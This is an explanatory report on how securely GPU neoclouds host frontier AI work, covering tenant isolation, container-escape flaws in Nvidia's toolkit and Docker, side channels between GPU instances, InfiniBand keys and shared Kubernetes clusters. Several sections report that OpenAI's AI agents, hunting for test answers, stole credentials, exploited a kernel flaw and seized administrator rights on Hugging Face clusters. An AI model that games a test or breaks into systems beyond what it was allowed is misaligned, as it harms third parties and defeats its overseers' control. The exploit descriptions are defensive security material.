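# How secure GPU neoclouds are as hosts for frontier AI work

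## GPU cloud providers and what an AI lab entrusts to them

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out clusters of GPUs, the processors on which AI laboratories train and run their models. Verdict, a business news site, lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe as the main ones. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) write in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that a colleague of theirs at the research firm SemiAnalysis coined the word around October 2024.

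A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud provider, here chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, that sells GPU access as one of many products. Neoclouds charge far less for GPUs. Verdict reports that hyperscalers charge two to seven times as much. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent GPUs from neoclouds, so a lab that signs with a hyperscaler may need to ask whose machines it will be using.

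### Four companies

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a cryptocurrency miner, and moved its GPUs to AI work as the crypto market cooled. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. It had more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power, double the figure at the start of the year, and it counts nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models among its customers.

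Crusoe also started in crypto, mining coins from 2018 with gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off because they could not sell it (HedgeCo.Net, *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation*, 2026). By September 2026 investors valued the company at $30.9 billion, and it claimed 1 gigawatt in operation out of more than 6 under contract (CNA, *AI infrastructure provider Crusoe valued at $30.9 billion in latest funding round*).

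Lambda sold GPU workstations to researchers before it rented out clusters. It is still private and has filed no public prospectus, so outsiders know less about it. SmartAsset's *Lambda IPO* (2026) cites a projection of more than $1.5 billion in revenue for 2026, and ServerNews' *ИИ-облако Lambda пытается привлечь $350 млн перед выходом на IPO* counted a dozen data centres in the United States in January.

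Nebius, which is officially based in the Netherlands, came out of Yandex, the Russian internet group that had to part with its Russian business after the invasion of Ukraine (Techzine, *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta*). Nebius (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $981 million, almost seven times the figure a year earlier, though that includes a self-driving unit and an education business. It has contracts for 4 gigawatts of power, but its data centres will not necessarily draw that much (ServerNews, *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность*, 2026).

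CoreWeave and Crusoe began by mining cryptocurrency for themselves, so they had no tenants (customers whose work runs on a provider's shared infrastructure). They learned to run GPUs in bulk before they had to learn tenant isolation, the controls that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another. This history doesn't establish how well they isolate tenants today.

### The layers of a rented cluster

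A training cluster is many servers working on one job. An attacker can enter at any layer, and people from more than one company control those layers.

The bottom layer is the building, which the neocloud often doesn't own. CoreWeave rents space for some of its servers from colocation providers, and its contracts require them to follow the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security frameworks. (SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls.) The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* describes a Texas project in which Hut 8 develops the data centre, Nvidia reportedly holds the lease, Lambda provides the cloud and Anthropic rents it. Anthropic's contract is with Lambda, but another company's staff or contractors may well have physical access to the building.

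Each server in the building normally contains a baseboard management controller (BMC) alongside its GPUs and ordinary processors. The BMC is a small, separate computer that lets the operator turn the server on, monitor it and reinstall its software remotely. Someone who takes over the BMC can control the server from below its operating system, and software the lab installs on the server may never detect the intrusion.

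Firmware is software stored in a component itself, such as the BMC, a GPU, a drive or a network card. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't change it. This matters more as components become computers themselves, and some network cards now have their own processor and operating system.

Two networks connect the servers. The frontend network links them to the internet, while the backend network, or fabric, links them only to each other so that GPUs can exchange intermediate results at high speed, often over a technology called InfiniBand. On its managed clusters, CoreWeave owns and runs the fabric, including the switches. Customers can see where their servers sit in the fabric but cannot operate it.

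Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the training program saves at intervals. CoreWeave advises customers to checkpoint regularly because any server may fail. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that point, so a long training run leaves near-complete models on disks that the provider operates. CoreWeave provides the storage volumes but leaves customers to protect the contents. It commits to accessing customer data only as far as critical operations require. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* describes encryption as a shared responsibility, in which the customer must choose between encrypted storage and a faster unencrypted kind. Time pressure gives a lab a reason to choose unencrypted storage.

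A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs where. The two common ones are Kubernetes, which places containers on machines, and Slurm, which comes from scientific computing. A container packages a program with everything it needs, and shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from other virtual machines on the same hardware. The control plane is the software that creates, schedules and manages the tenants' machines. Anyone who controls it can usually start programs on everything it manages.

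The lab's own software sits at the top: training code, data pipelines, container images, evaluation tools.

Flaws turn up in all of these layers. A publicly reported flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-23266, with a description of the affected versions. Nanos and colleagues point out that defenders and attackers read that description on the same day, so it matters how quickly the person responsible for the layer installs the fix.

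### Bare metal, virtual machines and managed clusters

That person changes with the form of rental. On bare metal the lab rents whole physical servers, usually with full administrator ("root") rights. With virtual machines it gets root inside the simulated computer while the provider keeps the real one. With managed Kubernetes or Slurm the provider also runs the scheduler, and the lab submits jobs. The usual division looks like this:

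| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Managed Kubernetes or Slurm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord |
| Server hardware and BMC | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Provider, but a tenant with root may be able to reach some of it | Provider | Provider |
| Network fabric | Provider | Provider | Provider |
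| Storage systems | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Lab | Provider on the real machine, lab on the virtual one | Provider supplies it; the lab may decide when to update |
| Scheduler and control plane of the cluster | Lab, if it runs its own | Lab, if it runs its own | Provider |
| Training code, container images, data | Lab | Lab | Lab |

Individual providers depart from the usual division of responsibility. Verda, a smaller GPU cloud, has separate columns for bare metal, virtual machines and platform services in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* for managed Kubernetes makes Crusoe responsible for the infrastructure and control plane and the customer responsible for the workloads, and splits the layers in between component by component. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), written for cloud customers in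 general, urges organisations to learn their duties for each offering they use. This is good advice for GPU clusters for two reasons.

A lab cannot tell from the name "managed Kubernetes" how a provider keeps its customers apart. CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes runs directly on physical servers with no hypervisor, and CoreWeave relies on the processors in its network cards to separate tenants. Nebius, which sells a product under the same name, isolates each tenant's Kubernetes cluster at the level of the virtual machine.

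Neoclouds and their customers share responsibility for updates. CoreWeave publishes new operating-system images and GPU drivers, but customers choose when to roll them out until their current version reaches the end of its life, when CoreWeave moves them off it. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* also makes customers responsible for the operating systems and firewalls of their virtual servers. Lambda patches its managed Slurm clusters on request, but customers do all the patching on unmanaged ones. An outdated driver on a rented cluster may therefore be the customer's fault, so a list of old software found on neoclouds is hard to interpret without knowing who was responsible for replacing it.

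Managed services also give the provider access to customers' systems. Lambda, for example, keeps access to customers' managed Kubernetes clusters so that it can monitor them and fix problems before the customer notices. Most customers will want this, but frontier labs mostly don't. According to Nanos and colleagues, they take bare metal, insist on zero-trust rules (every request must be verified, even from inside the network) and generally give the operator read-only access. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that virtual machines are quicker to start and hand over than bare metal, because the underlying operating system can stay as it is between tenants.

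Even so, the table shows that the provider keeps control of much of a bare-metal system. The lab controls the operating system and everything above it, while the neocloud or its landlord controls the BMC, the firmware, the network fabric and physical access. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a reference division of responsibilities for its cloud partners, assigns the operator even more, from the host's operating system down to the physical security of the site.

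### What is at risk, and from whom

The most valuable thing on the cluster is the model's weights, the trained parameters. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training run, and the owner cannot take the copy back. Training data may be costly, confidential or both. Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make one lab's training work better than another's, and they can leak through code, configuration files and even logs. Attackers can also steal compute to run their own jobs, or disrupt it and ruin weeks of training.

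A training job carries many credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other systems. They are easy to overlook because storing them is not the purpose of a cluster. In July 2026 intruders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, first took the credentials from a single worker machine. By July 11 they had administrator rights on several of the company's clusters, according to a timeline reconstructed by Nanos and colleagues.

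Those intruders were AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which the company says were looking for the answers to a test. Autonomous agents can therefore pose a threat in two ways. A criminal or a state can use them in an attack, and a lab's own model can become an attacker while it runs on a rented cluster. Security controls therefore also have to stop attacks that start inside the cluster.

AI's effect so far on the number of flaws is less clear. Nanos and colleagues counted CVEs in the Nvidia driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and were surprised to find no clear jump. They did find a surge across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, which they attribute to its heavier use and faster change. Neither result is very reassuring, because CVE counts measure published flaws, not attacks.

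GPU clouds still face the older kinds of attacker. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom, or computers to mine cryptocurrency on. States may want a lab's model weights, and they can be patient, hire specialists and pay bribes. They may also be after another of the provider's customers. At one provider, SemiAnalysis found that it could read monitoring data belonging to banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. A spy who broke in to target that agency could end up next to a lab's machines.

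Insiders include staff at the lab, the neocloud and the landlord. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, a single key held by the provider gave root access to every server, so one dishonest engineer or one stolen laptop might have been enough to compromise them all.

A malicious tenant starts with access to the provider's systems that an outside intruder lacks. SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers as a tenant between April and July 2026. In the worst case, its testers ran code across the boundary between two tenants, both of which they controlled. The firm sells research and ratings, and it withholds the names of most of the providers at fault, so outsiders cannot check many of its findings individually. It notified the providers and says that in every case it either received written confirmation of a fix or verified one itself.

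### What counts as mature security

A provider has mature security when its controls exist, work and stay current, and when it can demonstrate this to outsiders. A provider can meet some of these conditions and not others. One provider in the SemiAnalysis tests had set up a separate network partition for the testers, but it failed to isolate them because the default partition was still active, and 532 hostnames and endpoints were visible through it. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested stay current by tracking security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patch once a month or less often.

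Cluster performance is a separate matter, although the two often appear side by side in marketing. CoreWeave's results for the third quarter list a record in MLPerf, a speed benchmark, and a third consecutive Platinum grade in ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. MLPerf measures how fast a cluster runs. ClusterMAX includes a security audit but also tests performance and reliability, and a good overall grade can sit on top of a failed security check. Azure holds the Gold grade, and its Nvidia driver was below the minimum safe version in environments that SemiAnalysis tested. (The hyperscalers, evidently, are not always up to date either.)

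The absence of a reported breach does not show that a provider is secure. Google's Chrome team recently found a flaw that had been in the browser's code for 13 years, even though Chrome is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and nobody can rule out that an attacker found it first. A lack of reports is even weaker evidence that model weights are safe, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place.

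## Separating customers who share a server: containers, virtual machines and GPUs

A neocloud can separate two tenants on one server with containers or virtual machines. Containers are the weaker boundary because they share the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs in a container can see only that container's files and processes, but they constantly call on the kernel for memory, files and devices. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of those calls can give a program control of the whole machine, which is called a container escape. AI agents can exploit kernel flaws too. Nanos and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's training environment raised their privileges in July 2026 with the help of a recent, already public flaw in the Linux kernel.

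An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the physical server. Hypervisors do have flaws, but they expose far fewer functions to a virtual machine than a host kernel exposes to a container.

GPUs make containers weaker still. The driver that operates a GPU sits on the host (the machine that runs the containers), so it has to be connected to each container that needs a GPU. For Nvidia's GPUs, this is usually done by the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source tools that adds driver files and devices to a container as it starts. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that this step is risky because the toolkit works from the host, on files that the container's author supplied, before the restrictions on the container are fully in force.

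Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that many GPU clouds give each tenant separate physical servers within a shared cluster. Tenants who rent on demand are more likely to share a server with strangers. When tenants share a server, Patel and colleagues want each one in its own virtual machine, because a tenant who escapes from a container could look at another tenant's model weights.

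### Escapes through Nvidia's toolkit

The best-known escape of this kind is CVE-2025-23266, which its discoverers at Wiz named NVIDIAScape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explained in July 2025 that the toolkit runs a hook with root rights on the host. A hook is a small program that starts at a fixed point during container setup. Whoever builds a container image chooses its environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Hooks of this type inherit those variables unless a developer prevents it, and Nvidia's developers had not. Some environment variables can change what code a program loads, so a hostile image could make the hook run the attacker's code as root, outside the container.

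The attacker needs only permission to start their own container image, which many GPU clouds sell. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. CISA made that assessment the day after Wiz published, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later.

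Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before. Its researchers had set out to learn whether a shared GPU could expose other customers' models, prompts or datasets, but they dropped the GPU work when they saw how many possible ways there were to attack the toolkit.

The predecessor, CVE-2024-0132, was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The toolkit checked the location of files inside the container, and a hostile image could change what was there before the toolkit connected them. This made the host's entire file system appear inside the container. The attacker could only read it, but Wiz found a way to use that access to gain full control of the host. The toolkit was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases Wiz could have compromised a whole Kubernetes cluster that several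 tenants shared.

Nvidia released a patch on September 25, 2024, 26 days after the report, according to The Stack. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) told administrators to update immediately. The patch was incomplete, and Nvidia had to issue another for the bypass, CVE-2025-23359, so a provider that installed only the first patch remained exposed. The original flaw also affected gVisor, a Google tool that puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel. Providers often choose gVisor because they don't trust ordinary containers.

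More flaws followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 and the attack as complex, and recorded no exploitation at publication on July 1.

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, had a comparable weakness. When a user copied a compressed archive into a container, Docker unpacked it as root, using a program from the container instead of the host's own. A hostile image could therefore supply a doctored program, but the attacker had to wait for a user to copy in a compressed archive, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-41567*.

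Copying a file out of a hostile container can also endanger the host. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw that let such a container write to the host during the copy. An investigator collecting evidence from a compromised container might trigger the attack. The same class of flaw affected Docker Sandboxes, which some developers use to confine coding agents.

| Flaw | Program | What a hostile container can exploit | Fixed in version |
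|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Files that change between check and use | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A way around the 2024 patch | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Environment variables that reach a root program | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A gap between check and use | 1.19.1 |
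| CVE-2026-41567 | Docker | A decompression program inside the container | 29.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-17106 (CopyEscape) | Docker's copy command, Docker Sandboxes | The destination of files that a user copies out | 0.38.0 (Sandboxes) |

In most of these cases, a privileged program on the host relied on something the container supplied. Nvidia and Docker can fix each flaw, but GPU containers need such programs, which will almost certainly have more flaws. Wiz therefore advises designers to "assume a vulnerability" and put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, behind the container. Wiz sells tools that find vulnerable machines, so it gains when customers worry, but its advice matches the record in the table, and Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the customer's side.

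### What SemiAnalysis tested

SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in 2026 while preparing a new edition of its ClusterMAX rating. The results give some idea of how many of these lessons providers have applied. For most checks, the testers compared a program's installed version with the lowest version its maker considers safe, or looked for a faulty configuration. For some flaws, they built a working demonstration. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see.

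The testers used only vulnerabilities that were already public, some for more than three years. This makes the results more worrying, because an attacker could repeat them without secret knowledge, and one who knew of unpublished flaws could presumably do more. The testers gave each provider instructions for reproducing the problem and 90 days to fix it, and Nanos and colleagues say no deadline expired. When a provider was slow or confrontational, SemiAnalysis took its findings to that provider's customers and investors.

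That pressure probably helped. The published results are still hard to generalise from, even apart from the firm's commercial interest and the missing names. SemiAnalysis gives no failure rate per provider, so a reader cannot tell a company that failed one check from one that failed nearly all of them, or work out how common a given flaw is across the 25. The sample isn't random either, and the providers knew SemiAnalysis would be testing them. Some may have fixed problems first, and at least one, in a hurry, handed over a cluster it hadn't finished setting up.

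The testers wrote most of the code for their demonstrations by hand or with open models, because closed AI models often refused to help. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4, occasionally reported a flaw that wasn't there. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the results against a set of criteria.

The evidence for NVIDIAScape is more direct. The testers built a container image with a harmless payload that recorded what loaded it and under which user account. If Nvidia's privileged hook had loaded it, the platform was vulnerable. The escape still worked on several platforms in 2026, although Nvidia had published its fix in July 2025.

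On some of them, the testers gained root on a virtual machine but not on the physical server. The virtual machine had contained the escape, but the testers stopped there and did not check whether it would withstand a further attack. Their summary lists breakouts from virtual machines elsewhere in the campaign. They also consider it a design flaw to separate tenants with only a virtual machine, though a less serious flaw than using only a container. An attacker with root on a virtual machine gains little if it holds only their own containers, but can reach any other tenant's containers inside it.

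### Version checks and the hyperscalers

SemiAnalysis names some of the providers in its version checks, and those results don't support simply ranking hyperscalers above neoclouds.

In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks while an unnamed provider with a Bronze grade failed all four. The Bronze provider had outdated versions of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs), runc (the program that starts containers), Docker, and the firmware of its ConnectX network cards. Its Docker version, 29.1.3, was exposed to the archive flaw in the table. In another comparison, Azure did worse than CoreWeave because its Nvidia driver was outdated in both the Slurm and the Kubernetes environments that SemiAnalysis tested, although Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks on runc and the container toolkit.

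So the same company can pass in one environment and fail in another, and asking only whether Azure is safer than CoreWeave won't give a customer a useful answer. The results cover one hyperscaler and don't show how Amazon or Google would do. The Bronze provider may not be a neocloud, because Patel and colleagues gave Google Cloud a Bronze grade in March 2025.

An old version number is also weaker evidence than a successful escape. The minimum version rises whenever a vendor publishes a new bulletin, so a provider that fails may be a day late or a year late. Some flaws need conditions that may never arise on a particular platform, such as the compressed archive in the Docker case. On managed clusters, the customer may decide when to update. However, bad timing alone probably does not explain why a provider fails all four checks.

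Hyperscalers may well still be better on average, particularly compared with the weakest neoclouds. But a lab should compare the specific services it plans to rent. Whether a service uses virtual machines to separate customers matters more than whether a hyperscaler owns it.

### Customers who share one GPU

Providers can also divide one GPU among several tenants. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits it into instances, each with its own share of the processing units and memory. Nvidia advertises the separation as complete and enforced by hardware. Researchers have been finding exceptions for several years, mostly side channels, which let one tenant infer information about another from timing or other effects of the shared hardware.

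*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) summarises this earlier work. One group showed in 2023 that MIG instances share a cache of memory addresses. Another group found leakage between cache partitions that Nvidia meant to keep separate. A further attack, MIGraine, works across instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU, a setup that gives every tenant its own driver.

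*PAGE404* concerns the GH200, an Nvidia module that joins a 72-core Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly over a fast link, but it reads its own memory faster, so the hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. After 256 reads, by default, the hardware alerts Nvidia's driver, which moves a 64-kilobyte page to the GPU's memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified driver to work out that the GPU has 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all MIG instances share them. The attacks themselves need only an ordinary user's rights and the standard driver.

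The researchers found two leaks, one of which arises because there are so few counters. When a set is full, a newly counted region pushes out an old counter, so one tenant can erase a count another has built up. The other tenant notices that its page has not moved. Two cooperating programs in separate instances can use this as a covert channel, a hidden way to pass messages. The researchers sent 8,500 bits per second through it with an error rate of 1.5%.

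The driver leaks because it serves all the tenants. A spy who repeatedly triggers page moves can measure how long each takes, and the delays show when a neighbour is keeping the driver busy. As a covert channel this was almost as fast, at 8,100 bits per second, but succeeded in only about half the runs. It was more useful for spying:

- With 20 language models as candidates, the spy identified which one a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy.
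- For one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the spy estimated how many tokens (pieces of text) it had processed, with an average error of 4.6.
- The spy could tell ordinary processor benchmarks apart with up to 89% accuracy, even though they did not use the GPU.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also trained their classifier on a machine at CloudLab, an academic testbed, and tested it on a GH200 rented from Lambda. Accuracy dropped to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models. This shows that the fingerprints carry over between machines with different drivers. The researchers ran only their own workloads, so the test doesn't show that Lambda puts strangers on the same GH200. Lambda supported the study with $5,000 in credits.

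Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. They seem to be right, since the leaks come from the counters and the driver. Nvidia has the better case on severity, at least for now. The spy had to choose from a closed list of models, the largest of which had about three billion parameters, and the token estimate assumed that the victim handled one prompt at a time. A busy commercial service handles many at once, which would probably blur the signal.

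For model weights, the speed of the covert channel matters most. At 8,500 bits per second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years. An attacker would also first have to plant a cooperating program on the victim's side. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds to leak. The channel is therefore nearly useless for stealing a large model directly, but it could leak a credential that gives access to the storage holding the model.

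Nvidia's virtual GPUs don't support Arm processors like the GH200's, so tenants of different MIG instances on a GH200 run in containers and share one driver. For an attacker with a working container escape, using it would be easier than measuring delays.

Memory faults are a different threat because they change data. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. GPUHammer, the first such attack on the GDDR memory of GPUs, made machine-learning models less accurate. Two later attacks, GPUBreach and GeForge, gained privileges by using flipped bits to corrupt the tables that control access to GPU memory. GPUThor caused exploitable flips even on GPUs with error correction, which ought to catch them. Large training GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, HBM, so results on GDDR may not apply to them.

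### What remains when a lab rents whole servers

A lab that rents whole servers doesn't share a kernel or GPUs with other customers, so the leaks between MIG instances and the risk of another customer escaping from a container hardly concern its main training cluster. Both risks return when the lab rents less than a whole server. A researcher who rents a single GPU on demand to test a checkpoint may be putting the weights on a server shared with other customers, and those weights are as valuable there as on the training cluster.

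Container escapes still matter when a lab has a whole server to itself, because the lab may run hostile code without knowing it. Labs run images from public sources and let AI agents write and execute programs. Bare metal is worse than a virtual machine in one respect, because an agent that escapes its container has root on the physical server, with no hypervisor in the way. From there it may be able to reach the firmware or the network card's processor, or use credentials on the server to move to other systems. At Hugging Face, the cluster that the OpenAI agents took over had no rule to reject privileged containers, which give an attacker access to the host without an escape.

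On bare metal, the lab also has to patch the container toolkit and Docker. Wiz recommends starting with hosts that run images from public or untrusted sources. The lab can also run agents and unfamiliar images in virtual machines on its own servers, and run its trusted training code directly on separate hardware.

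## Separating customers on shared networks, control systems and monitoring

A lab that rents whole servers usually still shares the provider's network switches, storage systems and monitoring software with other customers. Even a customer that rents an entire data centre has to keep its interns, consultants and academic partners separate from one another, as Nanos, Nishball and Patel point out in *CoreWeave*, a review of that company for ClusterMAX 2.0.

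### The frontend network and storage

The frontend network normally runs on Ethernet, where operators separate customers with virtual networks. In the basic kind, the VLAN, the operator gives each server's connection a VLAN number, and the switches carry traffic only between servers with the same number. VXLANs do the same across larger networks. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that only the most advanced operators, among them CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, handled this separation on data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. The other operators handled it on the switches.

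In 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that some clusters had no virtual networks on the frontend. They consider it a design flaw for a provider to rely on firewalls instead. With firewalls alone, all tenants share one large network, and one wrong rule can connect two of them. If each tenant also has its own virtual network, the same wrong rule usually connects only that tenant's own servers.

Nanos and colleagues found similar problems in storage. Some systems didn't enforce permissions on volumes correctly, and others let customers reach the physical network underneath their virtual one. Faults in volume permissions matter more to a lab than most network faults, because its checkpoints are on those volumes. Nanos and colleagues list these storage problems among the ways they saw information about other tenants, such as names and sizes, but don't claim to have opened anyone's files.

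### Keys on the InfiniBand fabric

InfiniBand has no VLANs and instead relies on a central program, the subnet manager, to find every device on the fabric, give it an address and decide which devices may communicate. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* presents this central control as a security advantage, and it is one, because a tenant with root access to a server can't simply assign that server to another group. But a mistake in the subnet manager's settings can expose every tenant at once.

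The separation depends on keys, which are numbers that devices check before they accept a message. Three of them matter most here:

- The P_Key, or partition key, does the work of a VLAN number. Every packet of ordinary traffic carries one, and the receiving network card or the switch next to it discards packets whose key doesn't match. Fifteen of its 16 bits identify the partition. The remaining bit marks the device as a full or a limited member, and two limited members cannot communicate.
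- The M_Key, or management key, protects a device's settings, including its list of partitions. Only a subnet manager that holds the right M_Key can change them.
- The SA_Key protects the subnet administrator, a directory of the devices and services on the fabric. Anyone who wants to add or delete records there needs this key.

P_Keys depend on M_Keys because the subnet manager, which has to reach every device, sends management packets that are exempt from the partition check. If the M_Key is missing, an intruder with root on one server could try to pose as the manager. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore recommend a separate M_Key for each port and, where relevant, a setting that stops ordinary servers from sending management packets. A network card could also report a false identity, so operators can give the manager a fixed list of which device belongs on each port.

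None of these keys encrypts anything. NVIDIA's documentation describes them as access tokens with no part in cryptographic operations, which is more precise than the claim in an NVIDIA blog post that partitions separate tenants "cryptographically". P_Keys can keep tenants apart, but they don't hide traffic from the fabric's operator.

Every fabric also has a default partition, which lets the manager communicate with all the devices. Servers should be limited members of it, so that they can communicate with the manager but not with each other. If an operator leaves them as full members, the default partition connects all the tenants, even if the operator has set up the other partitions correctly.

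### Two fabrics that exposed other customers

Nanos and colleagues describe two fabrics on which customer separation had failed. They used InfiniBand's standard diagnostic tools to find both problems, and one of the providers had already installed these tools on the login machine.

On one fabric, the open default partition exposed 532 hostnames and endpoints. Some of the names revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions. The fabric's SA_Key was also wrong. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the SA_Key.

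An attacker would need much more than a list of names to copy the weights. InfiniBand lets one server read another's memory directly, but a further key protects that memory, and the testers did not try to bypass it. The list would still help an attacker choose a target. The other customers could probably see the testers' machines too.

The other fabric had no M_Key. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished commissioning the cluster. The testers' four nodes belonged to an isolated partition, as they should, but were also full members of the default partition. As a result, the testers could discover 80 nodes on the fabric, yet their own four couldn't reach one another in a basic connection test. Correct partitions alone would probably not have hidden the 80 nodes, because the tools that map a fabric rely on management packets.

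If four servers couldn't communicate, training would fail and the customer would soon notice. But a partition that is too open causes no errors, so a customer could work on it for months without noticing.

The unfinished cluster also had no active firewall on its servers, and it was the cluster where a single provider key gave access to every machine. Because it was unfinished, it is weaker evidence of what that provider gives paying customers, but it does show that the provider was willing to let an outside customer in before security controls were in place.

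A provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints, apparently the finding of the 532. The team argued that the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the date of the test from December to November 2025. If the provider's account is right, the finding was out of date when SemiAnalysis published it in April 2026, but it was still worth publishing for anyone who had rented there before the fix.

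*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), the article that contained the sentence, named two companies with wrongly configured P_Keys and SA_Keys: FPT Smart Cloud, based in Vietnam, and Ori, which had become part of Radiant. The later account of the 532 endpoints names neither company.

Operators make such mistakes because they don't know the technology well. Patel and colleagues complained in 2025 that Nvidia published little about the keys and that few people in the industry understood them. Nvidia acknowledges that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features because they know Ethernet better. Its fabric management software now offers ready-made security profiles that replace hours or days of manual configuration. The profile for ordinary bare-metal clouds is made for several tenants and sets up partitions, but a provider that chooses it doesn't get the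 full set of management keys, which comes only with a stricter profile.

### When tenants share a Kubernetes cluster

A Kubernetes control plane includes a scheduler, an API server that receives all commands, and a database that records the state of the cluster. On every server, an agent called the kubelet starts and stops containers. Namespaces may be all that separates tenants who share a cluster. A namespace is a labelled area with its own names and permissions, and it does not stop a container escape on a server that two tenants share.

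A program called vCluster gives each tenant what looks like a separate control plane inside a shared cluster. The operator can let tenants share the underlying servers (shared nodes) or give each tenant its own (private nodes). vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) recommends shared nodes only for internal use, where an organisation's teams more or less trust one another. A public cloud needs private nodes and a separate network for each tenant.

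One provider in the 2026 tests had chosen shared nodes for paying customers. The testers noticed when they saw the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical servers. Looking further, Nanos and colleagues found three more weaknesses:

- All the software installed on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages GPU drivers on every server.
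- The cluster did not correctly enforce a default-deny network policy, which blocks traffic between containers unless someone has explicitly allowed it.
- The kubelet on every server had an address that was reachable from the public internet.

Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its environment. They built a demonstration of one in an afternoon and used it against a second tenant the provider had set up for them.

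Private nodes would have kept the tenants' containers on different machines. A working network policy would have blocked connections between them, and putting the kubelets on a private network would have made them unreachable from the internet. Updated software would have had fewer known flaws for an attacker to use. This provider had none of these protections, so adding any one of them might well have left another way in. Sharing nodes was probably the worst mistake, because it made the tenants' separation depend on all the other settings being correct.

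vCluster has an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, and it sells products for setting up private nodes. Nanos and colleagues blame the configuration too, however, and the company admits that no boundary survives if the operator configures it wrongly.

The damage could have spread beyond the provider's own customers. Another tenant was a prominent company that sells access to open models, partly through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Its users could not easily have known whose servers handled their prompts. Nanos and colleagues say their tests made it possible to read data from public inference services. They also argue that an intruder could have inserted commands into the models' answers, which a coding agent that runs commands without asking would have executed. They didn't demonstrate this last step, but an intruder who controls the machine that generates the answers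 could do it.

The provider needed several reminders and took a few months to fix the cluster, which must have brought it close to the testers' 90-day limit. It mainly upgraded vCluster and followed the vendor's recommendations. vCluster says it helped the provider move to a stronger design before SemiAnalysis published.

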